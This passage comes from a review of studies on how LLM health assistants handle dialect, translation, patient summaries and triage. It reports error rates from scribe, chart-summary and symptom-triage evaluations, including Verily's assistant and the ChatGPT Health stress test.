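LLMs also tend to replace dialect with standard English. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), five of six models preferred to continue a dialect sentence with "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". That correction is harmless, but similar ones can change the symptom a patient describes. In African American English, "my chest be hurting" means that it hurts regularly. An assistant that changed this to "my chest is hurting" would turn a recurring pain into a current one.

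Stronger models may have largely overcome this, since dialect barely affected the leading models' diagnoses in Xia's study. *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap* (2025) found that most open models understood regional idioms much less well than standard ones, and that dialect speakers had to use a commercial model to be understood. Commercial models usually run on the company's computers, so a clinic that keeps patients' messages on its own machines may serve dialect speakers worst.

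### Two kinds of translation

A patient who doesn't speak the clinician's language needs their words translated both into that language and into medical terms. Spanish speakers, for example, may describe pain in "la boca del estómago" (literally "the mouth of the stomach"). In everyday English this is "the pit of the stomach", and the clinical term for pain there, in the upper middle abdomen, is "epigastric pain". A system can be good at one kind of translation and bad at the other, and the two large evaluations of 2026 mainly test translation between languages.

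*HealMed* (2026) measures how well models handle medical questions in nine languages. Its 1,000 items per language come mostly from exams, clinical text and experts' questions, and two bilingual medical experts reviewed every translation. On the multiple-choice and sentence-comparison items, 14 models scored an average of 2 to 4 points lower in German, Spanish and Portuguese than in English, and about 6 points lower in Japanese, Chinese and Thai. Their scores were 15.4 points lower in Swahili and 28.9 points lower in Zulu.

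The averages hide a large difference between models. In the three languages with the least digital text (Thai, Swahili and Zulu), the five commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored 79% to 84%, while none of the others exceeded 60%. The three models with medical training still scored 14 to 21 points lower in those languages than in the other six. Ten models used the wrong language or mixed languages in 31% of their written Zulu responses.

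Correcting the machine translations raised or lowered scores by an average of 4 to 6 points in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. Scores on an unchecked machine-translated test may therefore reflect the quality of the translation as much as the model's ability.

In *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*, Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues (2026) had four LLMs translate 22 patient leaflets from English into eight languages and back. They compared the results with the originals using vectors, as in concept normalization. Average similarity ranged from 0.92 for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.99 for Claude Opus 4.5. Tagalog and Haitian Creole scored about the same as Spanish.

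That is encouraging for leaflets, but the researchers acknowledge that a vector score may miss a wrong dose, or "take" in place of "do not take", and such errors can hurt people. They also tested only polished text translated from English into the patient's language, whereas an assistant that reads symptoms has to work in the other direction, from whatever the patient types.

The language a patient uses can affect a model's advice even when the model understands every word. Wong (2026), in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, gave Gemini 3.5 Flash the same case in six languages, 30 times each. The patient had a two-week headache, worsening blurred vision and morning nausea. The model rated the severity at about 8 out of 10 in every language, but its advice differed between languages.

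| Language | Sent to the emergency room | Same, with "located in the United States" added |
|---|---|---|
| English | 30% | 40% |
| Arabic | 30% | 90% |
| Chinese | 20% | 97% |
| Spanish | 13% | 70% |
| Hindi | 0% | 73% |
| Japanese | 0% | 47% |

Wong concludes that the model guesses the patient's country from the language and follows that country's habits. In support of this, placing the English-speaking patient in Tokyo lowered the rate to 7%. But if this were the whole explanation, naming the same country should have made the rates equal, and they ended up further apart. The study covers one case and one model, and no doctor judged which advice was right. Still, it suggests that the assistant ask where the patient is, which is easy and sensible.

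### Expressions with no clinical equivalent

Some phrases are hard to code in any language. In *Developing a Thai User Interface Terminology* (Tangchitnob, Ponthongmak and colleagues, 2026), doctors matched common terms from a Thai hospital's outpatient notes to SNOMED CT. The 2,054 terms produced 2,083 entries because some had several meanings. Of these entries, 85.5% had a full match, 12.5% had a partial match and 2% (42) had none.

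In the paper's own breakdown, more than half of the 42 were ambiguous words such as "lobe" and "node", although its abstract attributes most of them to cultural expressions or missing concepts. Ten combined several findings, and only nine lacked a concept. Some of those nine were ordinary terms such as "antipyretic medicine", a drug for fever.

One of the nine is หวิว, which can mean a fear of heights or a fluttering feeling in the stomach. A longer form, ใจหวิว, refers to the heart, and the researchers matched it to palpitations. An assistant would have to ask which meaning the patient intended. Thai notes also use the phrase "sleeping on several pillows" to describe someone who gets breathless lying flat. The nearest code is orthopnea, the medical term for that breathlessness. But patients may also prop themselves up because of heartburn, so the code is safe only if somebody has asked why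 they use the pillows.

The 2% probably understates the difficulty for an assistant, because clinicians wrote the notes and had already turned many of the patients' expressions into medical language. The researchers also kept only frequent terms, from one hospital.

Expressions of emotional distress are even harder to translate. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, DSM-5, describes several that match no single diagnosis. Shona speakers in Zimbabwe use *kufungisisa*, "thinking too much", for both distress and what they believe causes it. Some Cambodians describe *khyâl* attacks, in which a wind-like substance rises through the body and causes dizziness, a pounding heart and shortness of breath. Coding *kufungisisa* as depression or a *khyâl* attack as a panic attack would add a diagnosis that nobody had made, while coding only the dizziness would leave out what the patient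 fears is happening.

Models have trouble with untranslated phrases about mood. Shivaprakash, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Lost without translation*, collected phrases for depression, mania and normal mood in Indian languages. The models' vectors grouped the phrases by mood only when the researchers first translated the phrases with a high-quality system. Two models built for Indian languages also did poorly.

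### Who the studies left out

These studies included few of the people they are about. Gourabathina and colleagues used typos and extra spaces to represent patients with limited English or little experience of computers, but no such patients wrote the messages. They removed cases such as ovarian and cervical cancer to make gender swaps possible, and the later dataset excluded pregnancy and menstruation. The measured gap between women and men therefore does not cover conditions that only women have.

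The trials with live users also had narrow groups of participants. The Oxford trial included no children and nobody without internet access, and SymptomAI reached only people who used the Fitbit app. Xia's hospital cases left out anyone without a definite diagnosis.

These trials are a reasonable guide for adults who are comfortable typing to a chatbot in their country's main language. Errors are probably more common for a recent immigrant writing in Somali, or an older patient whose grandchild types the message, but nobody knows how much more common. A clinic that serves such patients would need to test the assistant on their messages first, with bilingual staff comparing each summary with what the patient wrote.

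## Errors in the summaries that clinicians receive

Measured error rates can differ several-fold depending on what researchers count as an error. Most of the evidence comes from AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinician's note, and chart summarizers, which condense notes already in the patient's record. Only a few small studies have checked the summaries that health assistants write after questioning patients.

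### How researchers count errors

Counting errors in a summary requires a reference text to compare it with, usually a transcript of the consultation for a scribe and the original notes for a chart summary. Some researchers use an expert's summary instead. A transcript contains passing details that a good clinician would leave out, so a strict comparison can exaggerate omissions. An expert's summary leaves out those details but can itself be wrong. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had AI models check 98 clinician-written notes from two collections against transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had discrepancies that mattered, averaging 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Scoring against notes like these would penalize an AI summary that followed the transcript faithfully.

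If the patient is simulated, researchers can also check the summary against the script, but simulated patients don't always follow it. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake*, one mentioned drinking wine occasionally although its profile listed no alcohol. A summary that correctly recorded the wine would count as an error if checked against the script.

Researchers cannot tell from a transcript alone which of a patient's concerns the assistant failed to ask about. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, propose that researchers first ask patients separately what they hope to discuss. They could then check whether each concern came up in the chat and whether it reached the summary, and so learn whether the assistant needs to ask better questions or summarize the answers better.

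The error rate also depends on whether errors are counted per fact or per summary. Suppose a patient's account contains 30 facts, and the assistant has an independent 2% chance of losing each one. The probability that it keeps all 30 is 0.98^30, or about 55%. About 45% of its summaries would therefore lose at least one fact, even though the developer could truthfully advertise that the assistant keeps 98% of facts.

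Published error rates can also mislead. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences of LLM-written notes and found fabrications in 1.47% of them. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project covered 450 notes, or about 29 sentences per note. If the fabrications fell at random, about 35% of the notes would contain at least one. The doctors also found omissions in 3.45% of sentences, but those were transcript sentences, so the two percentages do not show the ratio of omissions to fabrications.

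Both calculations assume that errors are independent, but real errors tend to cluster. One muffled recording, for example, can cause several. For a given number of errors, clustering means that fewer summaries are affected but the worst ones contain many errors. In Fox and colleagues' own audit, more than two thirds of the notes had no confirmed error and one had 18, though some of the 18 may be the same error counted twice.

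Many studies also rate severity, usually by asking clinicians what could happen if nobody corrected the error. These ratings need written criteria. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, two leading AI models rated the importance of the same clinical details with an agreement of 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A different pair of models using a written rubric reached 0.66.

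The reviewer's strictness may matter most. For *One note in three*, Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, producing 565 notes. AI models listed possible errors and then tried to refute each one. The researchers repeated the review on 115 of the notes with the same model, changing only its instructions. When the model had to reject any possible error it could defensibly reject, it confirmed at least one error in 27.8% of notes. When it had to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, it confirmed at least one in 96.5%. A model from another company, given the strict instructions, confirmed at least one in 54.8%.

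The strict figure is probably too low. Two clinicians looked at 13 possible errors that the strict review had rated important but rejected, and judged all 13 genuine. However, they also accepted nearly everything else the researchers showed them, so they may have been inclined to agree.

### Summaries of consultations

Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, gave seven commercial scribes the same recordings of eight simulated consultations. Actors played both doctor and patient, and the problems included headaches, a skin rash, a panic attack and memory loss. The researchers compared each summary with a human-checked transcript and counted omissions, fabrications and "factual inaccuracies", which contradict the recording and roughly correspond to distortions. Four doctors rated the severity of each error from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (fatal), and the researchers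 averaged the ratings.

| Error | Share of all errors | Share of this type rated 4 or higher | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 83.8% | 5.3% | Smoking habits or family history missing |
| Distortion | 8.3% | 17.6% | Pain recorded in the wrong part of the body |
| Fabrication | 7.8% | 18.8% | A non-smoker recorded as a pipe smoker |

A fabrication was over three times as likely to be serious as an omission, but omissions were so common that they still made up 60% of the serious errors. The median number of omissions per consultation ranged from one for the best scribes to six for the worst, so even the best scribes left something out of at least half of their summaries. Longer summaries were not reliably safer.

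Draper and colleagues also calculated an impact score that gives more weight to severe errors. An error of severity w scores e^w − e, where e is about 2.718. An error of severity 2 therefore scores 4.67 and one of severity 4 scores 51.9, so one severity-4 error counts as much as about 11 severity-2 errors. On a linear scale it would count as much as two. No data show which weighting is right, but the choice can affect whether a scribe with one dangerous error ranks above or below a scribe with a dozen trivial ones.

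The scribes made fewer errors when the doctor was clear. The headache consultation, which had a definite diagnosis and plan, had a median of zero errors, while the rash consultation, where the diagnosis was uncertain, had a median of five. The researchers suggest that unclear speech also caused errors, and they quote a patient who said, "I wouldn't say I had any, um, pain, really," which is similar to the invented patient's "no real pain." Their example of a fabrication is a summary that included "no chest pain" when nobody had mentioned the chest.

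Error rates were lower for real visits, though the standard was different. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), 31 physicians in California rated 356 notes that an AI scribe had drafted from their own appointments. They reported omissions in 18% of notes and fabrications in 11.5%. Another 9.3% contained real information in the wrong place, such as a spouse's anxiety medicine in the patient's list. Errors rated 4 or 5 on a harm scale from 0 to 5 appeared in 5.3% of notes, including a false statement that the patient had diabetes.

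These physicians counted a missing detail as an omission only if they would have written it down themselves, and they worked from memory, usually within a few hours of the visit. Draper and colleagues counted any clinical detail in the transcript that was missing from the summary. This difference in counting could alone explain much of the gap between 18% of notes and at least half.

Fox and colleagues found a different mix in their audit, where omissions were only 23.1% of confirmed errors and 31.3% of notes had at least one error of any kind. The share of omissions was low partly because reviewers had to refute any suspected error they could. They confirmed 32% of the suspected errors in doses and measurements but only 6% of the suspected omissions, since it is easier to show that a number is wrong than to prove that a missing fact should have been there. Omissions still affected 15.4%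 of the notes, close to the 18% that Taylor and colleagues reported. The evidence that omissions are the most common error is therefore good, but it depends on how readily reviewers call a missing detail an error.

Many of the errors in the audit were made-up details that filled gaps, like the ages and lab values that models added to clinical rewrites. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy. Aspirin is a standard early treatment for a heart attack, so a doctor who believed the note might withhold it. Two of the three scribes recorded examination findings for telephone consultations, in which nobody could have examined the patient. Another note recorded an ECG (a heart tracing) as done when the patient still had to book it.

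### Summaries of medical records

Kahl and colleagues evaluated a chart summarizer that Epic builds into its electronic health record system. In August and September 2024, ten physicians in San Diego tried it on recent patient records and rated 208 summaries. They commented on 147 of these, and two reviewers sorted the comments by topic. Praise was the most common topic, with 71 instances. Missing information came up 46 times, confusing information 20 times, and fabricated or wrong information five times.

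These counts of comments are a poor measure of how often the summaries were wrong, because nobody checked every summary against its notes. A reader is also more likely to notice a strange statement than a missing one, so omissions could outnumber fabrications by more than the comments indicate.

One summary left out that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although one of the source notes mentioned it. Other information was missing because the tool used a March 2023 version of GPT-4 that could process only 8,192 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time. In one case, this limited the summary to two notes. Later models can process far more text, so such omissions should be less common now.

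The most serious error the paper discusses involved aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. According to the paper's discussion section, the summary changed "moderate" to "severe", but according to the physician's comment, which the paper also prints, the cardiology note read "severe" and the summary "moderate". The direction of the error matters because severe stenosis with symptoms usually calls for a new valve. Overstating the disease could lead to unnecessary tests or referrals, while understating it could delay an operation the patient needs.

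*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) examined 100 summaries that an older version of GPT-4 wrote from emergency doctors' notes. Two trainee doctors compared each summary with the note. They found that 47% of summaries omitted something relevant, 42% contained a fabrication, 10% contained an inaccuracy and only 33% had no errors. Yet the average potential for harm was 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 7, and only three errors scored 4 or more. A hospital would probably reject the tool if it considered only the error rates, but might trust it too much if it considered only the average harm.

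The worst of the three was a diagnosis of vertigo, "likely due to a stroke", for a patient who had a migraine. The researchers had used notes with identifying details removed, and the model had filled in one of the blanks. This was the most common kind of fabrication, occurring 15 times. Ordinary notes don't have such blanks, so the 42% is probably too high for normal use, but they do lack some information, and a model could fill that in too.

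### How clinicians' own summaries compare

It is hard to judge software's error rate without a human error rate for comparison. Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, asked seven primary care doctors to write 70 simulated patient records, each covering ten consultations. For each record, GPT-4 and a different doctor then each wrote a summary of about 100 words. Three other doctors rated both summaries without knowing who had written them.

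The raters pointed out 11 inaccuracies in the AI's summaries and 12 in the doctors', or about one for every six summaries in each set. They called only one of the 23 a fabrication. GPT-4 wrote that a drug's dose had gone up because the patient's diabetes control was getting worse, when the doctor had raised it because the patient was tolerating the drug well. The AI's summaries were less likely to omit something important but contained more unnecessary detail. Overall, the doctors' summaries scored slightly higher, with 7.39 out of 10 to the AI's 7.00.

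The comparison has two weaknesses. Raters correctly guessed about 90% of the time whether a doctor or the AI had written a summary, so their opinions of AI may have affected the scores. The inaccuracies come from the raters' free comments, so a line-by-line check would probably find more in both sets of summaries. The study is still useful because it shows the problem with tests that treat the human version as perfect. The doctors took a median of seven minutes just to read a record, and clinicians in a hurry would probably make more mistakes.

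Other comparisons give mixed results. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (2026), reviewers scored 18 pairs of notes from the same appointments. Clinicians' notes were slightly more accurate (4.83 out of 5 compared with 4.67), and the AI's were more thorough (4.56 compared with 3.94). *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (2025), a vendor's evaluation of its own scribe, covered 97 visits. According to Fox and colleagues, its reviewers found fabrications in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. The reviewers evidently applied a strict standard, since they flagged a fifth of the physicians' notes, but they applied it to both sets of notes.

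A surgeon's summaries were clearly better than ChatGPT's in *Human medical documentation significantly outperforms ChatGPT‐4o in critical clinical dimensions* (2026), a study of children with orthopedic problems. The surgeon had over 25 years of experience and wrote each summary straight after seeing the patient, while ChatGPT worked from a transcript, so only the surgeon had seen how the child moved. An assistant that questions a patient before the visit also lacks such observations.

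### Whether summaries keep what matters to the patient

A summary can record every symptom correctly and still leave out why the patient came. Draper and colleagues found that the scribes often omitted stress at work and fears of cancer or dementia. For *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization*, Lizarazo Jimenez, Claros and colleagues (2026) asked ten patients and eight clinicians in southwest England what personal information a summary should include. The answers covered daily routines, support from family and friends, health goals, emotional health and what gives life meaning. Some older patients connected what gives their lives meaning to decisions about their care, such as not wanting to move into a care home or be resuscitated.

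Clinicians then used these topics to write model summaries of real US consultations about atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Five small open LLMs summarized 72 of the consultations with a prompt based on the same guidelines. The transcripts contained an average of 3.6 pieces of personal information, and the best LLM's summaries contained an average of 0.8. Nearly half of its summaries (35 of 72) contained none, although all but one of the conversations had some.

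Reviewers compared the LLM's summaries with the clinicians' without knowing who had written each one. The two were similar in completeness and fluency, but the LLM's were less accurate because they sometimes included medicines or procedures that nobody had mentioned. A general quality score could easily hide this loss of accuracy. The researchers chose models with 3 to 8 billion parameters because the hospital could run them without sending patients' conversations to another company. Stronger models might follow the prompt better, but the study did not include any.

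These were also conversations with a doctor. An assistant might collect more personal information because it has no other patients waiting, or less if its questions cover only symptoms. Either way, a worry about cost like the shopkeeper's would reach the doctor only if the model was prompted to include such information and did so.

### Summaries of what patients tell an assistant

*Feasibility, safety and clinician-assessed quality of a large language model-based system* (Pichi, 2026) is the study closest to everyday use. Patients at an eye clinic filled in a questionnaire on their phones before the visit, and GPT-4o mini turned their answers into a summary. The prompt banned diagnoses, treatment advice and unsupported conclusions. For 50 visits, two clinicians compared the summary with the patient's answers. They gave 76% of summaries full marks for fidelity and 84% for completeness, and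 88% needed no more than minor edits to wording or format.

The clinicians found no unsafe outputs in the 50 summaries, but with a sample this small, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. The definition of "unsafe" included invented diagnoses and medicines, contradictions and unsupported content, but not omissions, the most common error in most of the scribe studies. Nobody asked the patients whether the summaries were right. The task was also easier than summarizing a chat, because the form had already sorted the answers under headings and most patients finished it in about a minute and a half.

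In *PCP-Bot* (Rao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), researchers without medical training acted out ten invented cases in conversation with a voice assistant based on ChatGPT-4o, which produced 30 summaries. Ten physicians rated the summaries about 4 out of 5 for usefulness, relevance and readability. The abstract reports a "low hallucination rate" of 0.51 but gives no unit. If this means fabrications per summary, there was about one for every two summaries, which is not low. If it is an average on a rating scale, it could mean almost none.

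The other studies with real patients that Sorin and Klang review mostly measured time, completeness or satisfaction. In a trial with 2,069 participants in China, specialists found reports from an assistant called PreA more helpful than control reports, which contained only the patient's age and sex. In a pilot at a children's emergency department, 31 patients or caregivers gave their histories to ChatGPT-4. Clinicians liked the summaries but noticed missing details about earlier visits. Sorin and Klang conclude that such results do not show whether AI helps clinicians identify the patient's main problem more accurately.

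Even a perfect summary leaves out anything the conversation did not cover. *Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking* (Thawinwisan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much chatbots covered in 66 simulated cases, using checklists that physicians had written for each case. The best chatbot, a small open model with detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning, covered 72.3% of the items. A version with minimal instructions and no reasoning covered just over half, as did a commercial symptom checker with fixed questions. If a summarizer then kept 90% of what the best chatbot had collected, the clinician would receive about 65% of the checklist items, but a test that compared the summary only with the transcript would give a score of 90%.

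The scribe and chart studies are a better guide to the kinds of error an assistant will make than to how often it will make them. LLMs write the summaries in all three settings, and very different products drop details and fill gaps with plausible ones. However, a scribe can copy a doctor's words, such as a spoken diagnosis, while an assistant has to choose the medical term itself. Sorin and Klang give the example of a patient who says "I think this is anxiety" and a summary that reads "Symptoms caused by anxiety." A doctor in the room would probably have questioned the patient's theory before anything reached the note.

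Scribes invented names and allergies when replies were inaudible, a problem that typed answers avoid. But an assistant still lacks information about anything it did not ask, and when models rewrote patients' accounts, they filled similar gaps with standard negative findings.

Physicians do not do this task especially well either. Sorin and Klang cite a study of 6,722 emergency patients in which the patient and the physician described the main complaint differently in 32.6% of cases. Some of those differences were probably reasonable, since a physician may put a more dangerous symptom first. An assistant's summary could include both accounts.

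## How translation errors can lead to unsafe advice

An error in a summary harms a patient only if someone acts on it, usually when the assistant or a clinician uses the summary for triage.

### From a wrong word to delayed care

When the assistant questioned the invented patient carefully, it learned that the chest tightness began in the spring and that this week it came on after one flight of stairs instead of three. Suppose that the assistant instead turns "no real pain" into "denies chest pain" at the start. The mistake could then spread like this:

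1. The assistant's notes now contain dizziness since Tuesday and no chest symptom.
2. Its next questions are about the dizziness. The patient mentions the new blood pressure tablet, which explains the dizziness well. The assistant never asks about the stairs, so it never learns that the tightness is getting worse.
3. It rates the case as routine and tells the patient to call their doctor about the tablet within the week.
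4. The patient takes the stairs slowly and waits. They did mention their chest, and the assistant did not seem worried about it.
5. The doctor reads "denies chest pain", lowers the dose and sees no reason to examine the patient.
6. A few days later a clot blocks the narrowed artery, and the patient has a heart attack that an earlier examination might have prevented.

The advice in step 3 and the doctor's decision in step 5 are reasonable for a dizzy person with no chest symptoms. Someone who checked the advice against the summary would find nothing wrong.

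Harm could still be avoided at any of these steps. The patient might mention the tightness again, a relative might insist on a visit, or a nurse might ask about the chest out of habit, so many errors in summaries do no harm. But a summary can change how urgent a case seems to the reader, as it did for the medical students in the MedPerturb experiment.

The same sentence can also send someone to hospital unnecessarily. Suppose a different patient types it. Their chest tightness on the stairs has not changed in two years, and doctors have already examined their heart. The dizziness again comes from a new tablet. The assistant writes "Presyncope and chest pain since Tuesday", which changes dizziness to near-fainting and tightness to pain, and dates both symptoms from Tuesday although only the dizziness began then. The old complaint now looks new and dangerous, so the assistant tells the patient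 to call an ambulance.

Hospital staff would probably record an ECG, repeat blood tests over several hours and perhaps order a scan. The patient loses a day and may get a large bill, other patients wait longer, and an unclear result can lead to more tests. After a false alarm, the patient may also be slower to act on a real warning.

### Undertriage and overtriage rates

The undertriage rate is the share of people needing urgent care whose cases the assistant rates as less urgent than they are. The overtriage rate is the share of people not needing urgent care whose cases it rates as more urgent than they are. The two rates have different denominators, and the second group is far larger in everyday use.

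Suppose 10,000 people consult an assistant and 200 of them have an emergency. With 10% undertriage, the assistant tells 0.10 × 200 = 20 of those 200 to wait and sends the other 180 to emergency care. With 5% overtriage, it also sends 0.05 × 9,800 = 490 people who don't have an emergency. About 27% of the 670 people it sends have an emergency.

A more cautious version might halve undertriage to 5% but triple overtriage to 15%. It would miss 10 emergencies instead of 20, but send 1,470 people to hospital needlessly instead of 490. That is 98 extra visits for each additional emergency it identifies. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the missed emergencies are and how much room the hospitals have.

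Some studies calculate undertriage rates over all cases, which makes undertriage look rarer. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three chatbots on respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 undertriaged 4.7% of all 150 responses, but 8% of the 50 that concerned high-risk cases. The rates were 9.3% and 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 13.3% and 22% for Grok 4.1. The high-risk rates matter more for safety, though each is based on only 4 to 11 errors.

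### Verily's test of its own assistant

The health technology company Verily tested its Personal Health Assistant before wider clinical use. The assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, asks the patient questions and then recommends immediate care, a nonurgent appointment or self-care. Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues (2026) report in *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* that it missed two of its three safety targets.

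The researchers used an LLM and a published book of telephone triage protocols for nurses to create 800 cases, and kept 772 after removing duplicates and cases involving children. A simulated patient answered the assistant's questions and revealed facts only when asked. Five experienced physicians judged each case without seeing the assistant's advice. The most common judgment counted as correct, and ties generally went to the more urgent level.

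There is no agreed standard for how often a remote symptom assistant for adults may be wrong. The researchers therefore based their targets on trauma surgeons' guidance, published studies of remote triage, and the fact that nobody can examine the patient remotely. They set the strictest target for urgent cases, where mistakes are most dangerous. To pass, the assistant's error rate had to have a 95% confidence interval entirely below the target.

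| Error | Cases | Rate (95% interval) | Target | Met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent case rated lower | 28 of 406 | 6.9% (4.6–9.8%) | Below 5% | No |
| Nonurgent case sent to self-care | 56 of 305 | 18.4% (14.2–23.2%) | Below 15% | No |
| Nonurgent or self-care case rated too high | 40 of 364 | 11.0% (8.0–14.7%) | Below 30% | Yes |

The assistant's failure on the urgent result was narrow, because the interval includes rates below 5%. With this many cases, it could have missed only about 11 and still passed. The study was also small for testing three targets at once. When planning it, the researchers estimated that an assistant performing as well as they assumed would have about a 71% chance of meeting all three.

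The assistant missed urgent problems in 28 patients, telling 27 of them to book a nonurgent appointment and one to manage at home. Most of the overtriage was mild. In 23 of the 40 cases, the assistant told someone who could have stayed home to see a clinician. It told 17 of the 364 patients without an urgent problem (4.7%) to seek immediate care.

The physicians disagreed on most of the urgent cases that the assistant missed. It missed 3 of the 312 cases that all five rated as urgent, and 25 of the other 94 (about 27%). This is partly reassuring, since a doctor might have given some of those patients the same advice. But people most need help deciding in unclear cases, and a missed one can still be an emergency.

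Real users would probably get worse results. The assistant received each patient's diagnoses, recent lab results and a summary of the past year's medical visits, which many people could not supply. Simulated patients also tend to describe their symptoms more clearly than real ones. Half the cases were urgent by design, so the number of errors in a normal population would be very different. Verily paid for the study and employed all its authors, but a company has little reason to exaggerate its own product's failures.

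### The ChatGPT Health stress test

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot that can use people's medical records. In February, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York published the first independent safety test of it in *Nature Medicine*. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the team wrote 60 cases from 21 specialties, and three physicians used guidelines from 56 medical societies to decide how urgent each case was. The team tested 16 versions of each case, 960 in all, varying details such as the patient's race and gender, whether they had insurance, and whether someone played down the symptoms.

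ChatGPT Health's errors were concentrated in the most and least serious cases. It undertriaged 52% of emergencies. It also overtriaged nearly 65% of the cases that needed only home care by recommending a doctor's visit (Medical Economics, *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test*, 2026). It did not send any patients without an emergency to the emergency room (Healthcare Brew, 2026), so the overtriage is a smaller problem than the percentage suggests.

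ChatGPT Health recognized strokes and severe allergic reactions as emergencies. It did worse on asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, where it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In one asthma case, it identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting.

The chatbot is also supposed to show a crisis-line banner when someone is at high risk of suicide, but the banner appeared in only four of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts. It appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when the person described how they would harm themselves.

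An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew that the test's design was "a misleading reflection" of how ChatGPT Health performs in real situations. The company told Medical Economics that the product is built for conversations in which people answer follow-up questions, whereas the test asked for one recommendation from one message.

A replication partly supports OpenAI. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, re-examined the 60 cases and found that the 52% comes from the only four for which emergency care was the single acceptable answer, two about asthma and two about diabetic ketoacidosis. Each of the four had 16 versions, giving 64 responses. Of these, 33 rated the urgency too low, and 28 of the 33 concerned asthma. The 52% therefore excludes the strokes and allergic reactions that the chatbot handled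 well. The finding is better described as one tool usually underrating one kind of asthma attack than as chatbots missing half of all emergencies.

The asthma answer is also open to dispute. The patient in the symptoms-only version could still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler, and the physician who reviewed the replication did not think emergency care was the only defensible advice.

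Fraile Navarro and colleagues then gave the 60 cases to six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They compared the original wording with a version that gave the same facts in a patient's style. They also compared answers given as a letter, from A (stay home) to D (emergency care now), with answers in ordinary prose. Two LLMs converted the prose answers into letters for scoring.

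| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable level, all 60 cases | Undertriage, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original test's rules | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Prose | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's style | Prose | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's style | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

So the models could look about as unsafe as ChatGPT Health, or much safer, depending on how they had to answer. None of the prose answers scored as undertriage told the patient to stay home. For ketoacidosis without lab results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones (the acids that build up) immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency room if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check. The scoring rules ignored conditional advice, so this counted as "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours".

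Whether such an answer is safe depends on what the patient does next. If the conversation continues, the patient could report the reading and get firmer advice. But someone who is vomiting at 2 a.m. may read "be seen today" and wait for the clinic to open. The study could not test this because each conversation ended after one reply. The researchers also acknowledge that their design cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it.

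The replication also does not show that ChatGPT Health itself is safe, because the researchers could not access it from Australia. The comparison above used only the basic version of each case. On those versions, ChatGPT Health underrated one of four emergencies, so the other versions made its results worse. In a smaller check that suggests why, the researchers gave two models all 16 versions of the symptoms-only asthma and ketoacidosis cases. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time, but Claude Opus did so in only seven of 16 asthma versions and nine of 16 ketoacidosis versions. Its recommendations varied most when the message included an "anchor", such as someone playing down the symptoms. A patient who writes "but no real pain" is also playing down the symptoms.

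In a similar test, OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians, instead leaned toward caution (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026, *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*).

### Errors of translation and errors of judgment

A translation error, such as "denies chest pain" in the invented heart attack case, leads an assistant to judge urgency from the wrong facts. ChatGPT Health instead made an error of judgment in the asthma case, where it correctly identified the warning signs but still told the patient to wait. Better questions and a verbatim record of the patient's words could prevent the translation error, but would not have changed the asthma advice.

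To separate the effect of wording from the effect of missing facts, researchers need to change only the wording, or remove facts and see whether the advice changes. Fraile Navarro and colleagues' replication does both for triage.

Patient-style wording alone did not consistently lower the models' accuracy. When the models chose a lettered answer, they were slightly more accurate on the patient-style cases (84.4%) than on the originals (81.8%), but when they answered in prose, they were about two points less accurate. This agrees with Xia's finding that style hardly affects strong models' diagnoses.

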